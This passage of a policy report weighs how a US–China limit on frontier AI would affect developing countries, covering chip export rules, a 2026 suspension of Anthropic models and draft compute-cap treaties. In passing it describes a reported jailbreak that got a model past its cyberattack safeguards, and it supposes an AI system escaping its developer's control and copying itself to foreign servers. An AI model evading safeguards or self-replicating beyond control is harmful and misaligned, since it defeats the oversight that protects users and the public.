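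The UAE could do the most damage to enforcement in the short run. It has the money and electricity for very large data centres, and a developer that wanted to escape a cap could rent them. But it is also easy to pressure, because it relies on American chips and military protection. Nvidia supplied processors for 52 per cent of the AI infrastructure projects that one think tank tracked worldwide, which Joshi cites to show how few countries can do without the United States.

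India's present computing power would worry the drafters less. The supercomputer that G42 is to build there has a rated speed of eight exaflops, or eight billion billion calculations a second. At full speed, it would take almost five months to perform 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold above which a 2025 California law treats a model as frontier. Large training runs usually reach less than half of a machine's rated speed, so a year is more realistic. Leading American models passed that threshold well before 2026.

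India's engineers are a stronger asset, but the target of 10 million a year overstates their strength. It includes everyone from data labelers to doctoral researchers, and most will be near the bottom of that range. Many of the best work in California or in the Indian offices of American companies, as Raja Mohan notes, and the Indian government cannot recall them to make a point about sovereignty. They would matter for enforcement if India acquired enough chips to employ them on a frontier project at home. The promised investment would help with that, but much of it depends on American companies and therefore on American permission.

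Mineral exporters have less leverage than they may think. Chile could not withhold copper from AI developers without withholding it from everyone else, which would ruin its own economy. Malaysia's factories would be harder to replace quickly, but if Malaysia closed them, it would lose its customers to Vietnam or the Philippines. Withholding an input also doesn't help anyone evade a cap. It only makes AI more expensive, which would not help a government that wants more access to the technology.

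The states that could do most to block the hardware are outside the Global South. Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, and the Netherlands builds the machines that print them. Neither took part in the US–China talks. Taiwan would be especially hard to include because Beijing regards it as part of China and would not let it sign as a state, so the agreement would need some indirect way to cover the island's factories.

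Joint drafting by the United States and China would weaken countries that refused to join. A country that rejected a cap backed only by the United States could buy Chinese chips. If both suppliers sold only to members, it would be left with the chips it already had, which would fall further behind each year. Smuggling and training methods that need fewer calculations would partly make up for this. Over a few years, the gap in enforcement could therefore shrink for a country with few chips but persist for one that had stocked up before the text was signed. A long negotiation would give the Gulf states and India time to stockpile chips.

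If Kenya refused to join the agreement, no frontier training run would escape the rules as a result, but the drafters might still regret the refusal. Kenya has already asked for mandatory testing and verification, so nobody could blame its refusal on indifference to safety. African states also hold 54 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly, and the drafters would need many of them if they wanted the kind of endorsement the Assembly gave the NPT in 1968.

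Poor countries with few chips would still matter in an emergency. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and copied itself to rented servers in Nairobi or São Paulo, somebody there would have to find it and switch it off. Responding to incidents would therefore require more countries to cooperate than a cap on training, which could work without Kenya because Kenya has no data centre large enough to exceed it. The response could fail in any country that has a data centre but no reason to cooperate.

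## How access to chips and models has been rationed

Kenya could not exceed a cap on training because most of the computing power that training needs is in two other countries. In 2025 the United States had 75 per cent of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI clusters (large groups of chips that work together), China had 15 per cent and the rest of the world had 10 per cent, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). That year American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13. Fears that a joint agreement would restrict access stem partly from this concentration, but more from what the United States has done with its share since January 2025.

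Both counts are rough. The first counts clusters by location, whoever uses them, and leaves out any that researchers don't know about. Chinese companies rent many chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated in October 2026 that rented capacity would make up about 24 per cent of China's total by the end of the year, with three quarters of it in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. China therefore has more computing power than the 15 per cent suggests, and Malaysia has less than its data centres suggest. The second count depends on a judgement about which models are notable, and a specialised research model counts as much as a frontier one. American and Chinese companies make almost all the leading general-purpose models, according to the same United Nations report. Figures for private investment don't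 show how far behind China is, because they leave out state funds.

At several steps in making AI chips, a single company has at least 80 per cent of the world market: ASML in the Netherlands for the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan for manufacturing, and Nvidia in the United States for design. The United States claims legal authority over many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, so its officials can restrict what a Brazilian company buys from a Taiwanese factory.

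### Three groups of countries

On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the US Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion framework. The rule barred exports of advanced chips to adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, exempted 18 allies, including Britain, France, Japan and South Korea, and capped exports to about 120 other countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

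The middle group included India, Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore, the UAE and most of Africa. The few African states under American arms embargoes, such as Libya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, were grouped with China. None of the 18 exempt allies was in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The standard cap was about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips per country until the end of 2027, with exceptions for small orders and for data-centre operators that Washington had approved. India's shared national pool has since passed 34,000 processors, so the cap might not have limited its public programme at first. But one large private data centre could have used the whole allowance.

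The framework also contained the first American export control on model weights, a model's trained parameters. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) describes a control on closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Exporting their weights would require a licence, which officials would refuse by default unless the destination was on a favoured list. Open models, which anyone can download, were exempt. So was any closed model trained with less computation than the most heavily trained open one, which meant the control would loosen as developers released larger open models. The control also covered models that foreigners trained abroad on American chips. A company in Bangalore that trained a frontier model on chips it owned might have needed US permission to sell a copy to a buyer in Nairobi.

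The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) justifies its controls by citing concern that advanced models would help people build weapons of mass destruction, attack computer networks and conduct mass surveillance. It also cites a 2018 law under which national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science and technology. Because that law makes staying ahead a security aim, it is hard to argue that the controls were about security and not about keeping a lead.

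The caps never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. It complained that the rule would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Indian diplomats could have made the same complaint. But in that announcement the administration promised American technology only to "trusted foreign countries" and closed with the aim of maintaining "global AI dominance".

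### The rule of November 2026

The administration took 18 months to produce the replacement it had promised. In the meantime it made deals country by country and relaxed its policy towards China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption of refusal for H200-class chips, which are powerful but no longer Nvidia's best. Since January 2026, officials have considered licences for these chips case by case.

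On 16 November the Commerce Department released a new rule and formally repealed the Diffusion framework, including its control on weights. The first of the new rule's two main parts applies worldwide. It requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that rents a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Russia, Iran or other countries under American arms embargoes. The limit is roughly the output of 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials had previously advised that American export rules did not cover renting out computing power, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This part therefore extends American control from the chips to how their foreign owners use them.

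The second part requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department said the risk of diversion was "higher-than-normal". It also adds conditions for the UAE, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries that already needed such licences.

| Countries | Framework of January 2025, never enforced | Rule of November 2026 |
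|---|---|---|
| Britain, Japan | Exempt from the caps | No general licence requirement |
| India, Kenya, Nigeria | National cap | No general licence requirement |
| Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand | National cap | Licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States |
| UAE | National cap | Licence, unless Washington has approved everyone involved |
| Libya, Democratic Republic of the Congo | In effect barred | Licence, and a limit on renting abroad |

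The new rule is much milder than the old one for India and most of Africa, but it includes a procedure for adding countries to its list. An earlier press report put South Africa and Norway on that list, but accounts of the final version did not include them, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

Joining American groupings did not protect a country from tighter US chip export controls. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica and, like the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting technology that same month. Neither Singapore nor Malaysia protested much. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore's prime minister offered to help American officials inspect companies there, and that Malaysia's trade minister told data-centre operators to comply. Singapore then opened talks on keeping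 "trusted access" for its users.

The exemption for American companies matters most to the argument about ownership. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, said the rule would hurt telecoms companies, research institutes and sovereign AI projects, among others, because they want to own their chips. Those who rent from an American cloud provider would suffer less. Hendrichs expected delays of months for new projects with Chinese links. He made this forecast the day after the announcement, and the rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effects. But under its text, a Malaysian university can now more easily rent advanced computing from an American company than own the chips itself.

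The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Josh Gilbert, another analyst CNA interviewed, thought it could give Washington a "fresh bargaining chip" with Beijing. If he is right, the two powers could already bargain over Malaysian and Brazilian access to chips, though neither has said that they did.

### Eighteen days in June

By June 2026 the control on model weights was no longer being enforced, but the US government found another way to restrict models. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to block only foreign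 nationals immediately. Its other models stayed available.

Much of what is public about the order comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting it as a mistake. The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern, but it understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and rival models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

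In late June, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a limited group, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls a few days later, on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. If access depends on a model's alignment with American interests, foreign users cannot count on it when their own interests differ.

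CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the order did not require a general shutdown, though commentators abroad have often described the episode as Washington cutting off the rest of the world. In one respect the order was harsher than the Diffusion framework, which had spared 18 allies, because it treated a British bank the same as a Kenyan one.

It is hard to say how much damage the suspension did. Semafor reported "massive disruptions" for companies and governments outside the United States, but gave no figures. Ahmad (2026), in *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, an essay published in Pakistan, gives hypothetical examples of a Pakistani university, an Indian hospital and a Nigerian financial company that discover that what they have built into their work is only licensed. Customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models or on a competitor's.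 The larger effect was probably on planning, since any ministry that now builds a service on an American model has to consider what it would do if it suddenly lost access.

While the models were still offline, G7 leaders met in France and discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models, according to The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026), which cites Reuters. Anthropic and Google DeepMind used the summit to call for an American-led coalition to set international rules. The article does not list the partners or give criteria for trust. A writer at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, concluded in The Indian Express' *Don’t bet on an AI trickle-down* that access was becoming a privilege Washington could extend or revoke at will.

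That is a fair description of June, although a government that takes security seriously will want to revoke some access. It would be odd to demand that foreigners have a permanent right to use any American model, however dangerous it turned out to be. The writer complains more reasonably that India has no binding guarantee of access, only goodwill that may end at the next American election.

### What each power offers

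The United States wants to sell a complete "AI stack" of American chips, cloud services and models to countries that accept its conditions. The offer grew out of the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Ahmad says that Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology chief, rejected multilateral governance at the New Delhi summit and preferred bilateral deals. American officials call the result sovereign AI. Ahmad replies that a government that grants sovereignty can also take it away, and compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Pakistan later faced decades of American sanctions over its nuclear programme, so Ahmad regards the knowledge it received as only leased.

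Leasing AI can be sensible for a poor country because it avoids the cost of hardware that will be obsolete in a few years. Most countries that use aircraft don't build them, and a clinic in Lusaka needs a model that works more than it needs to own one. The problem is the terms of the lease. An airline that falls out with a plane's maker can usually keep flying the plane, at least until it needs parts, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable within hours. Trump's statement in November that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad made the offer even less dependable, since data centres are a large part of what the stack would contain.

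China mainly offers developing countries training and models that anyone can download. At a UN-hosted summit in Geneva in July, Chinese officials and executives pitched open models to ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and other countries, while the heads of the leading American developers stayed away, according to Semafor. Later that month Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on courses and seminars over five years. That is 1,000 a year, or fewer than eight for each member of the G77, and a seminar place may mean only a week in Shanghai. Semafor quotes the technology analyst Kyle Chan as saying that China's AI diplomacy doesn't have "much substance".

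Open models are worth more than the seminars. They cannot be revoked once released. As the United Nations report observes, a country can also run them on its own machines, so sensitive data need not leave the country. But anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model, and the developer cannot see or stop misuse. This matters especially for poorer countries, which the report also finds are more vulnerable to misuse.

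Free models can create dependence too. The US State Department told Semafor that Chinese partnerships tend to end in reliance on Chinese infrastructure and inferior technical standards. The charge comes from a competitor, but some officials whom China was courting had similar doubts. The developers of many Chinese models do not disclose their training data, and an economic agency that used one to study the chip industry might get answers that reflect Beijing's view of Taiwan. Users who notice such a slant can retrain an open model to remove it, if they have the skill.

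Tanzania and Cameroon have responded by hedging. Chinese companies built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans, yet Nkundwe Mwasaga, who runs the country's ICT Commission, told Semafor that America "leads the pack". He is developing a national system on which local start-ups can use either American or Chinese models. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants that was trained on its government's data and runs on an IBM mainframe. Each country would lose less if one supplier withdrew, though neither will own a frontier model this way.

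Downloaded models also become outdated, and their users depend on the developer to release new ones. Beijing or the company could decide to stop those releases. This dependence is milder than a renter's, because the old model keeps working, but a country that relied on free releases would fall behind over several years if they stopped.

### Aimed at China, felt elsewhere

Defenders of the American controls say that they target China, and there is good evidence of this for the November rule. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years and faces allegations, which it denies, of diverting some to China, according to The Tech Portal. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue but used only about 1 per cent of the chips itself, according to Head Topics. Ryan Fedasiuk, of the Foundation for American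 Innovation, told Hindustan Times (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*) that officials had picked countries where they knew of smuggling routes or large-scale renting. He was less sure about Brazil, which he called the outlier. The five countries include a member of Pax Silica and two founders of WAICO, which also suggests that Washington chose them because of where the chips were going and not to punish China's friends.

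The defence is weaker for the Diffusion framework. Officials could have barred China and inspected suspicious buyers without capping chip exports to a hundred or more countries that had done nothing wrong. They feared that chips would reach China through those countries, but they also wanted the largest clusters to stay in the United States or with close allies. The stated reason for the June order was a security flaw. That order also applied to the closest US allies, so it is poor evidence of a plan against the Global South.

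These documents show that the United States, under two presidents, intended to stay ahead in AI and was willing to make other countries bear part of the burden. They do not show that it intended to keep Kenya or India poor in AI, but that distinction may not reassure a country outside the contest. Such a country has more reason to be reassured by how short-lived the harshest measures were. Washington dropped the caps before they took effect and restored access to the models within three weeks, partly because American companies wanted their customers back.

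All of these restrictions were American, so they are better evidence of how the United States acts alone than of what it would agree to with China. China has publicly condemned such controls for years, and a treaty that spread them would need its signature. But American rules already affect China's free models, because Chinese developers train some of them on rented American chips. The White House has said that Moonshot, a Chinese developer, trained its open model Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand, according to Fedasiuk. If the new licences close off those servers, the next such model could be weaker or come later for everyone who would download it, including the hospital in Dar es Salaam.

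## How limits on frontier AI could preserve a lead or shrink it

American export controls restrain other countries while American developers carry on. A joint limit on frontier AI could restrain the leaders too, so its effect on the countries behind them is harder to predict. A cap on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, could help India catch up or keep it behind permanently, depending on seemingly minor clauses about old models, licences, chips and amendments.

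No government has published a draft agreement between the United States and China to limit frontier AI, but researchers have. The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would put the two countries in charge of a worldwide limit. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence before people know how to control it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a looser arrangement in which rival powers hold each other back by threatening sabotage.

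### A leader and a follower

Suppose a leading country has trained a model with 5×10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP) and a follower has trained one with 5×10²⁴, a hundredth as many. Each year the leader makes its largest training run five times bigger, and the follower makes its own three times bigger. The starting points and the follower's rate are invented. The leader's rate is the top of the range of four to five times a year that Scher and colleagues cite from the research institute Epoch AI.

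Without an agreement, the gap after t years is 100 × (5/3)ᵗ. If everyone must stay at or below the leader's present level, the leader stops advancing immediately, and the follower catches up when 3ᵗ = 100, so t = ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years. The table shows where both would be at that point under different rules.

| Rule | Leader's largest model (FLOP) | Follower's largest model (FLOP) | Gap |
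|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 4.3×10²⁹ | 5×10²⁶ | About 850 |
| Nobody may exceed the leader's present level | 5×10²⁶ | 5×10²⁶ | None |
| Leader keeps its model, and no new run may exceed 10²⁵ | 5×10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 50 |
| Leader stops, and the follower cannot buy more chips | 5×10²⁶ | 5×10²⁴ | 100 |
| Leader may keep growing, and nobody else may exceed 10²⁵ | 4.3×10²⁹ | 10²⁵ | About 43,000 |

A treaty that left the gap at 50 or 100 would look like lock-in to a government that compared that gap with today's. But without the treaty the gap would grow to 850, so the treaty would keep that government from falling much further behind. Much of the disagreement about lock-in is over whether to compare the treaty's outcome with the present or with a future race. The comparison with a future race is fairer, provided that the leader actually stops and that the race would have gone as the example assumes.

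The result is sensitive to growth rates. If the follower only doubled the size of its runs each year, it would need 6.6 years to reach the leader's present level, and without an agreement the leader's runs would by then be more than 40,000 times as large as the follower's. If the follower's runs grew fourfold each year, it would need 3.3 years, and the gap without an agreement would be about 210-fold. If both countries' runs grew fivefold each year, a common ceiling would close the gap in 2.9 years, while without an agreement it would stay at 100-fold.

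A follower that grew fivefold a year while the leader grew threefold would catch up without help in about nine years. A rule that let the leader keep its model but capped everyone else would make the follower's disadvantage permanent. Countries that expect to grow quickly therefore have the most to lose from a badly designed limit.

The 850-fold gap may be too high, because few people expect fivefold growth to continue for long. The leader might run out of money or electricity before it reached a run of 4.3×10²⁹ FLOP, about 850 times the size of its present one. The example also assumes that the follower can pay for a hundredfold increase. Kenya has no frontier training run to scale up, so a common ceiling would do little to improve its position. Only the few countries with money, chips and engineers, such as India and the UAE, could use the room below a ceiling.

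### One ceiling for everyone

A uniform ceiling lets the follower catch up without anyone's help, but how long that takes depends on the ceiling's height. Suppose the drafters set it at ten times the leader's present level, to give companies some room. The leader would reach it in 1.4 years, by which time the gap would have grown to a factor of about 210. The follower would reach it 6.3 years from the start.

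Even a limit on AI capabilities that applied equally to every country would disadvantage those that are behind, because they could catch up with the leaders but never overtake them. An Indian government that hoped to lead the world in AI would have to give up that ambition. The leading countries have little reason to offer an equal limit unless they fear the technology more than they value being ahead.

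If drafters thought that today's largest models were already too dangerous, they would set the ceiling below them and have to decide what to do about the models above it. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the ceiling they propose by mid-2025. Deleting such models would take services away from users, and nobody can recall weights that a developer has published, so the practical choice is to let owners keep them, which is known as grandfathering. In the example, a ceiling of 10²⁵ would stop the follower in under eight months, with the leader still 50 times ahead. Like the NPT's cut-off date, the rule would favour countries that had acted early without naming any.

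The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for not exempting weapons that countries already have, since it requires its members to destroy them. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on both the convention and the NPT for an early draft of a moratorium on dangerous AI development.

Training methods also improve, so an old model's advantage may not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a new model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would match the leader's old one after about three and a half years, and either country could train it. A ban on research into better methods would prevent this and make the old advantage permanent. The safety argument for such a ban is that better methods would eventually let people build dangerous models under any ceiling.

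### The price of permission

A treaty could also require a licence for models above some threshold. Applicants would have to pay for testing, security and paperwork, and much of this costs the same whatever the size of the model. If compliance cost each applicant $20 million, again an invented figure, it would add 2 per cent to the cost of a billion-dollar training run and double the cost of a $20 million one.

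LaForge (2024), an analyst at the American think tank New America, argued in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* that licensing and heavy reporting duties might suit Brussels or Beijing but could stifle start-ups in Nairobi or Brasília. He gives no cost figures. The burden would depend mostly on how much training compute a model can use before it needs a licence. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, hardly any start-up in Nairobi would ever need one, while at 10²² FLOP some would.

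Hendrycks and colleagues doubt licensing because good practice changes every year and most government agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They suggest making developers partly liable if someone uses their system to cause great harm. Developers would not have to wait for a licence, but a small company would find it harder than Google to insure itself against a catastrophe.

Who receives the licences could matter more than what they cost. If American and Chinese developers qualified and kept growing while everyone else stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP, the gap in the example would reach about 43,000, far worse than with no treaty. A security standard that only the richest companies could afford might be enough to cause this, even if the rule did not mention nationality.

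### Chips and published weights

A follower that cannot buy more chips has few ways to train a bigger model. It can train for twice as long, but hardly for a hundred times as long. The hundredfold gap in the example is also optimistic, because AI chips typically last only a few years, and a country that lost access to new ones would eventually lose the computing power it has.

Banning the release of weights mainly hurts countries that never meant to train a large model. Publishing weights would close the gap faster than anything else in the example. If the leader published its 5×10²⁶ model, the follower could run it the same day and skip four years of training and expense.

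A ban on releasing model weights could be narrow. Hendrycks and colleagues want an international agreement that covers models as capable as expert virologists, because terrorists could use them to design a pathogen. An agriculture ministry that wants a model to advise farmers would lose little if developers could remove the dangerous knowledge before releasing a model, but it would lose a lot if every strong general-purpose model met the threshold for the ban. They noted in March 2025 that some leading systems without safeguards already outperformed experts on several virology tests. A test score is weaker evidence of danger than a successful experiment, but a treaty that relied on such scores could ban nearly all new open models.

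### Who can move the threshold

A treaty that caps training compute would have to lower the cap regularly, because better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same compute. If methods improve threefold a year, officials would have to cut the cap by a factor of 81 over four years to hold capability steady. The power to revise the cap therefore matters more than its initial level.

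If the leader controls revisions to the ceiling, a follower can do everything right and still not catch up. Suppose the ceiling starts at the leader's level of 5×10²⁶, and the leader has it lowered to 10²⁶ after two years. If the follower's largest training run had reached 4.5×10²⁵ by then, it could only slightly more than double that. If the leader kept its old model, that model would still have used five times as much compute as the follower was allowed. The leader could truthfully say that methods had improved ninefold over those two years and that the old ceiling had become unsafe. A follower without its own experts could not tell whether that was the real reason for lowering it.

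### What the example leaves out

Training compute is a rough measure of ability, since a model trained with a hundred times as much is better but not a hundred times better. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend both on how capable a country's AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them. Two countries with identical models would be far from equal if one could run a million copies and the other ten thousand. A cap on training might even widen this gap, because the leader could use its idle training chips to run models for customers.

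The leader can also use its models to do AI research. An Indian analyst argued in The Indian Express that AI's outputs feed back in as inputs, so the leader's advantage compounds and the follower's lag becomes harder to close. If he is right, 4.2 years is too long for a follower to wait. By the time it had trained a model as large as the leader's, the leader would have better methods and could build more capable models with the same compute.

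Leaders also accumulate data and customers. A bank that has used an American model for four years will not switch just because an equally large Indian one is available. Skilled staff are even scarcer. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and think a few hundred of them may be critical. Most of the factors the example leaves out make a uniform ceiling less of an equaliser than it suggests. One has the opposite effect, because a follower can copy methods that the leader had to discover.

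### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues would ban all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Anyone could train freely below 10²² FLOP. Runs between the two limits would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, and developers would have to show the treaty's technical staff all their code and data. Owners could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

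A ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would greatly reduce the lead in new models. American and Chinese companies would have to stop far below the leader's level in the example, and the paper lists the loss of the American technological lead among the plan's drawbacks. India could easily reach the ceiling. According to the paper, 16 Nvidia H100 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in two years. The 34,000 processors in India's shared national pool could do it in about eight hours if they were all H100s working as one machine.

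However, the draft would preserve the gap between existing models. The leader in the example would keep a model 100 times the size of the follower's, and a country that had trained nothing before the treaty would remain at least a factor of 500 behind the leader. At recent rates of progress, better methods would close that gap in under six years, but the draft bans research that would make training much more efficient. Poorer countries could keep using existing open-weight models but would have no right to use anyone's closed models.

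Joining the treaty would help most with access to chips. The draft presumes that sales of AI chips to members will be approved and sales to everyone else refused, so Malaysia would get better terms as a member than it has under the American rule of November 2026. Chipmaking machines would be much harder to get, because each sale would need the unanimous consent of the treaty's Executive Council. The council could also limit world chip production to the amount needed to replace old chips and allow modest growth. If most of the new chips went to the owners of the old ones, the United States would keep its large lead in computing power.

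The Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China. It could add members, and the authors expect it to include other states with significant power or specific leverage over AI. The council could, by unanimous agreement, change the thresholds and amend the treaty without the consent of the treaty's other members, who could suggest amendments and attend a conference every three years. Inspecting a suspicious site would require the council's unanimous consent, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory.

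A member that objected could leave the agreement on a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips (roughly $500,000 worth in 2025). If it then appeared to be building superintelligence, other members could sabotage or bomb its data centres as a last resort, and they would have promised one another not to retaliate. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is easier to leave and gives its nuclear powers less control over amendments.

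Scher and colleagues argue that the small council is realistic, because no agreement works without the United States and China, and fast, because few governments have to agree. Only council members would pay for the regular budget, which would be a relief to poor countries. The draft weakens the argument from speed by already letting the head of the technical body change thresholds at once for 30 days in an emergency, which would leave time for a wider vote afterwards. Speed is also no reason to let either country veto inspections of itself.

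The paper says there is no political will for its plan and presents the route to it as hypothetical. The two leaders would first issue a joint declaration. Their governments would then set up secure channels, warn each other of large training runs, and offer their reporting formats to other countries as a template. The dialogue and incident channel of September 2026 resemble the early steps, but neither government has endorsed the plan.

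### Deterrence and joint laboratories

Hendrycks and his two co-authors propose no limit on compute. (They are an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the founder of a company that supplied data for training AI.) They expect that if any state races towards superintelligence, its rivals will hack its data centres or, if that fails, bomb them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think fear of such attacks could restrain the leading states without long treaty negotiations. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

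*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence of this kind would slow AI development without halting it permanently. Slowing the leader would help the follower catch up. If the leader's training runs only doubled in size each year while the follower's still tripled, the hundredfold gap would close in about 11 years. But only states that can carry out the threat can restrain others this way. Brazil could not plausibly threaten a data centre in Texas, although the United States could do so to one in Brazil.

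Smaller states' access to advanced AI would depend on who classifies them. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep advanced chips and the most dangerous models from "rogue actors", which include "small pariah states", but would like several "responsible states" to have such models. They name no body that would decide which states are responsible, so the decision would probably fall to the countries that make the chips. Sellers would need licences for high-end chips, and a chip could switch itself off in an unauthorised country. They do not propose to deny chips to ordinary developing countries. Even so, a country such as Vietnam could not be sure that the chips its hospitals relied on would keep working.

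Other researchers would move the most advanced training into a shared institution, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records.

| Proposal | Limit on training compute | Who could exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody, apart from approved exceptions |
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²⁴ FLOP | A multinational consortium |
| Bilge | 10²³ FLOP | A joint laboratory, up to 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP |
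| Hendrycks and colleagues | None | Any state, at the risk of sabotage |

Under Bilge's limits, the joint laboratory could train a model five times the size of the follower's in the example and a twentieth the size of the leader's. A follower with a share in the laboratory would gain a lot. If the two leaders ran it alone, all other countries would be further behind than before, because they would have to stop training at 10²³ FLOP and would have no claim on the laboratory's work.

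### Who gains from restraint

The best argument for accepting a limit, even an unequal one, is that countries with weak defences have the most to fear from AI. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers often have the advantage. An engineered pathogen copies itself while doctors are still looking for a treatment. Power grids and water systems run on software that can go unpatched for years, and an attacker needs only one flaw. They write about American national security, but their argument applies with more force to a city whose water company has no security staff.

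Weaker countries also have reason to fear the leaders. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. A limit that stopped the United States and China from building it would protect Mexico from that at least as much as it protected either of them from the other. If superintelligence killed everyone, as MIRI fears, a country's rank in AI would not matter. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, assuming that AI came to outperform people at every task. These are guesses by people who build AI, not by professional forecasters. But even a much smaller risk would give a country with no frontier companies good reason to want a limit, because it would share the danger but little of the profit.

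LaForge weighs this against the risk of "missed use", the gains in farming, health and education that poor countries forgo if they adopt too little AI. Most of those gains don't require a bigger model than today's, so a cap on training would block fewer of them than restrictions on chips or open weights would. He also writes that AI is already displacing workers in the Global South, which gives some governments another reason to welcome a slower pace.

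Restrictions on access could also undermine the safety argument. A cap on new training leaves today's models with everyone who already has them, including criminals who have downloaded one. A water company needs a good model to find the security flaws in its own software before attackers do. A treaty that kept such models from Ghana on security grounds could therefore leave the country more vulnerable to attack.

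Some critics go further and call safety a pretext for holding other countries back. They could cite Hendrycks and colleagues, who openly want "the broader Western world" to remain "at the forefront". The charge does not fit Scher and colleagues, whose proposed ceiling would burden American companies the most. Motives are hard to prove, and a government can sincerely fear AI and also like being ahead.

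A more useful test of each clause is whether the world would be less safe if it bound the drafters too. MIRI's ceiling already binds them. The refusal to sell chips to non-members applies only to outsiders, but it has a safety purpose, because nobody would be monitoring how those chips were used. The veto over inspections of one's own territory fails the test because it makes cheating easier for the two countries most capable of it.

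The safety argument supports a limit on frontier AI, but it doesn't justify every unequal term attached to that limit. If the United States and China offered only a limit with unequal terms, Malawi might reasonably accept, because it has no plans to train a frontier model and would gain some protection. India would give up much more, and has more power to ask for better terms.

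## Concessions on access, technology and money

India could ask the United States and China to change the limit, or ask for something in return for accepting it. The drafters would probably prefer to offer concessions, because that leaves the text under their control. No such treaty exists yet, and neither government has offered anything for joining one, so what they might offer has to be inferred from general proposals on AI and from the promises in earlier treaties.

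Excluded countries complain that they have no part in the drafting, that the duties would be unequal, and that they could lose access to AI. None of the likely concessions would address all three complaints.

| Concession | Complaint it answers | Cost to the two powers | Conflict with containing dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed use of frontier models | Loss of access | Little money, but the power to cut customers off | Small, because the developer can refuse requests |
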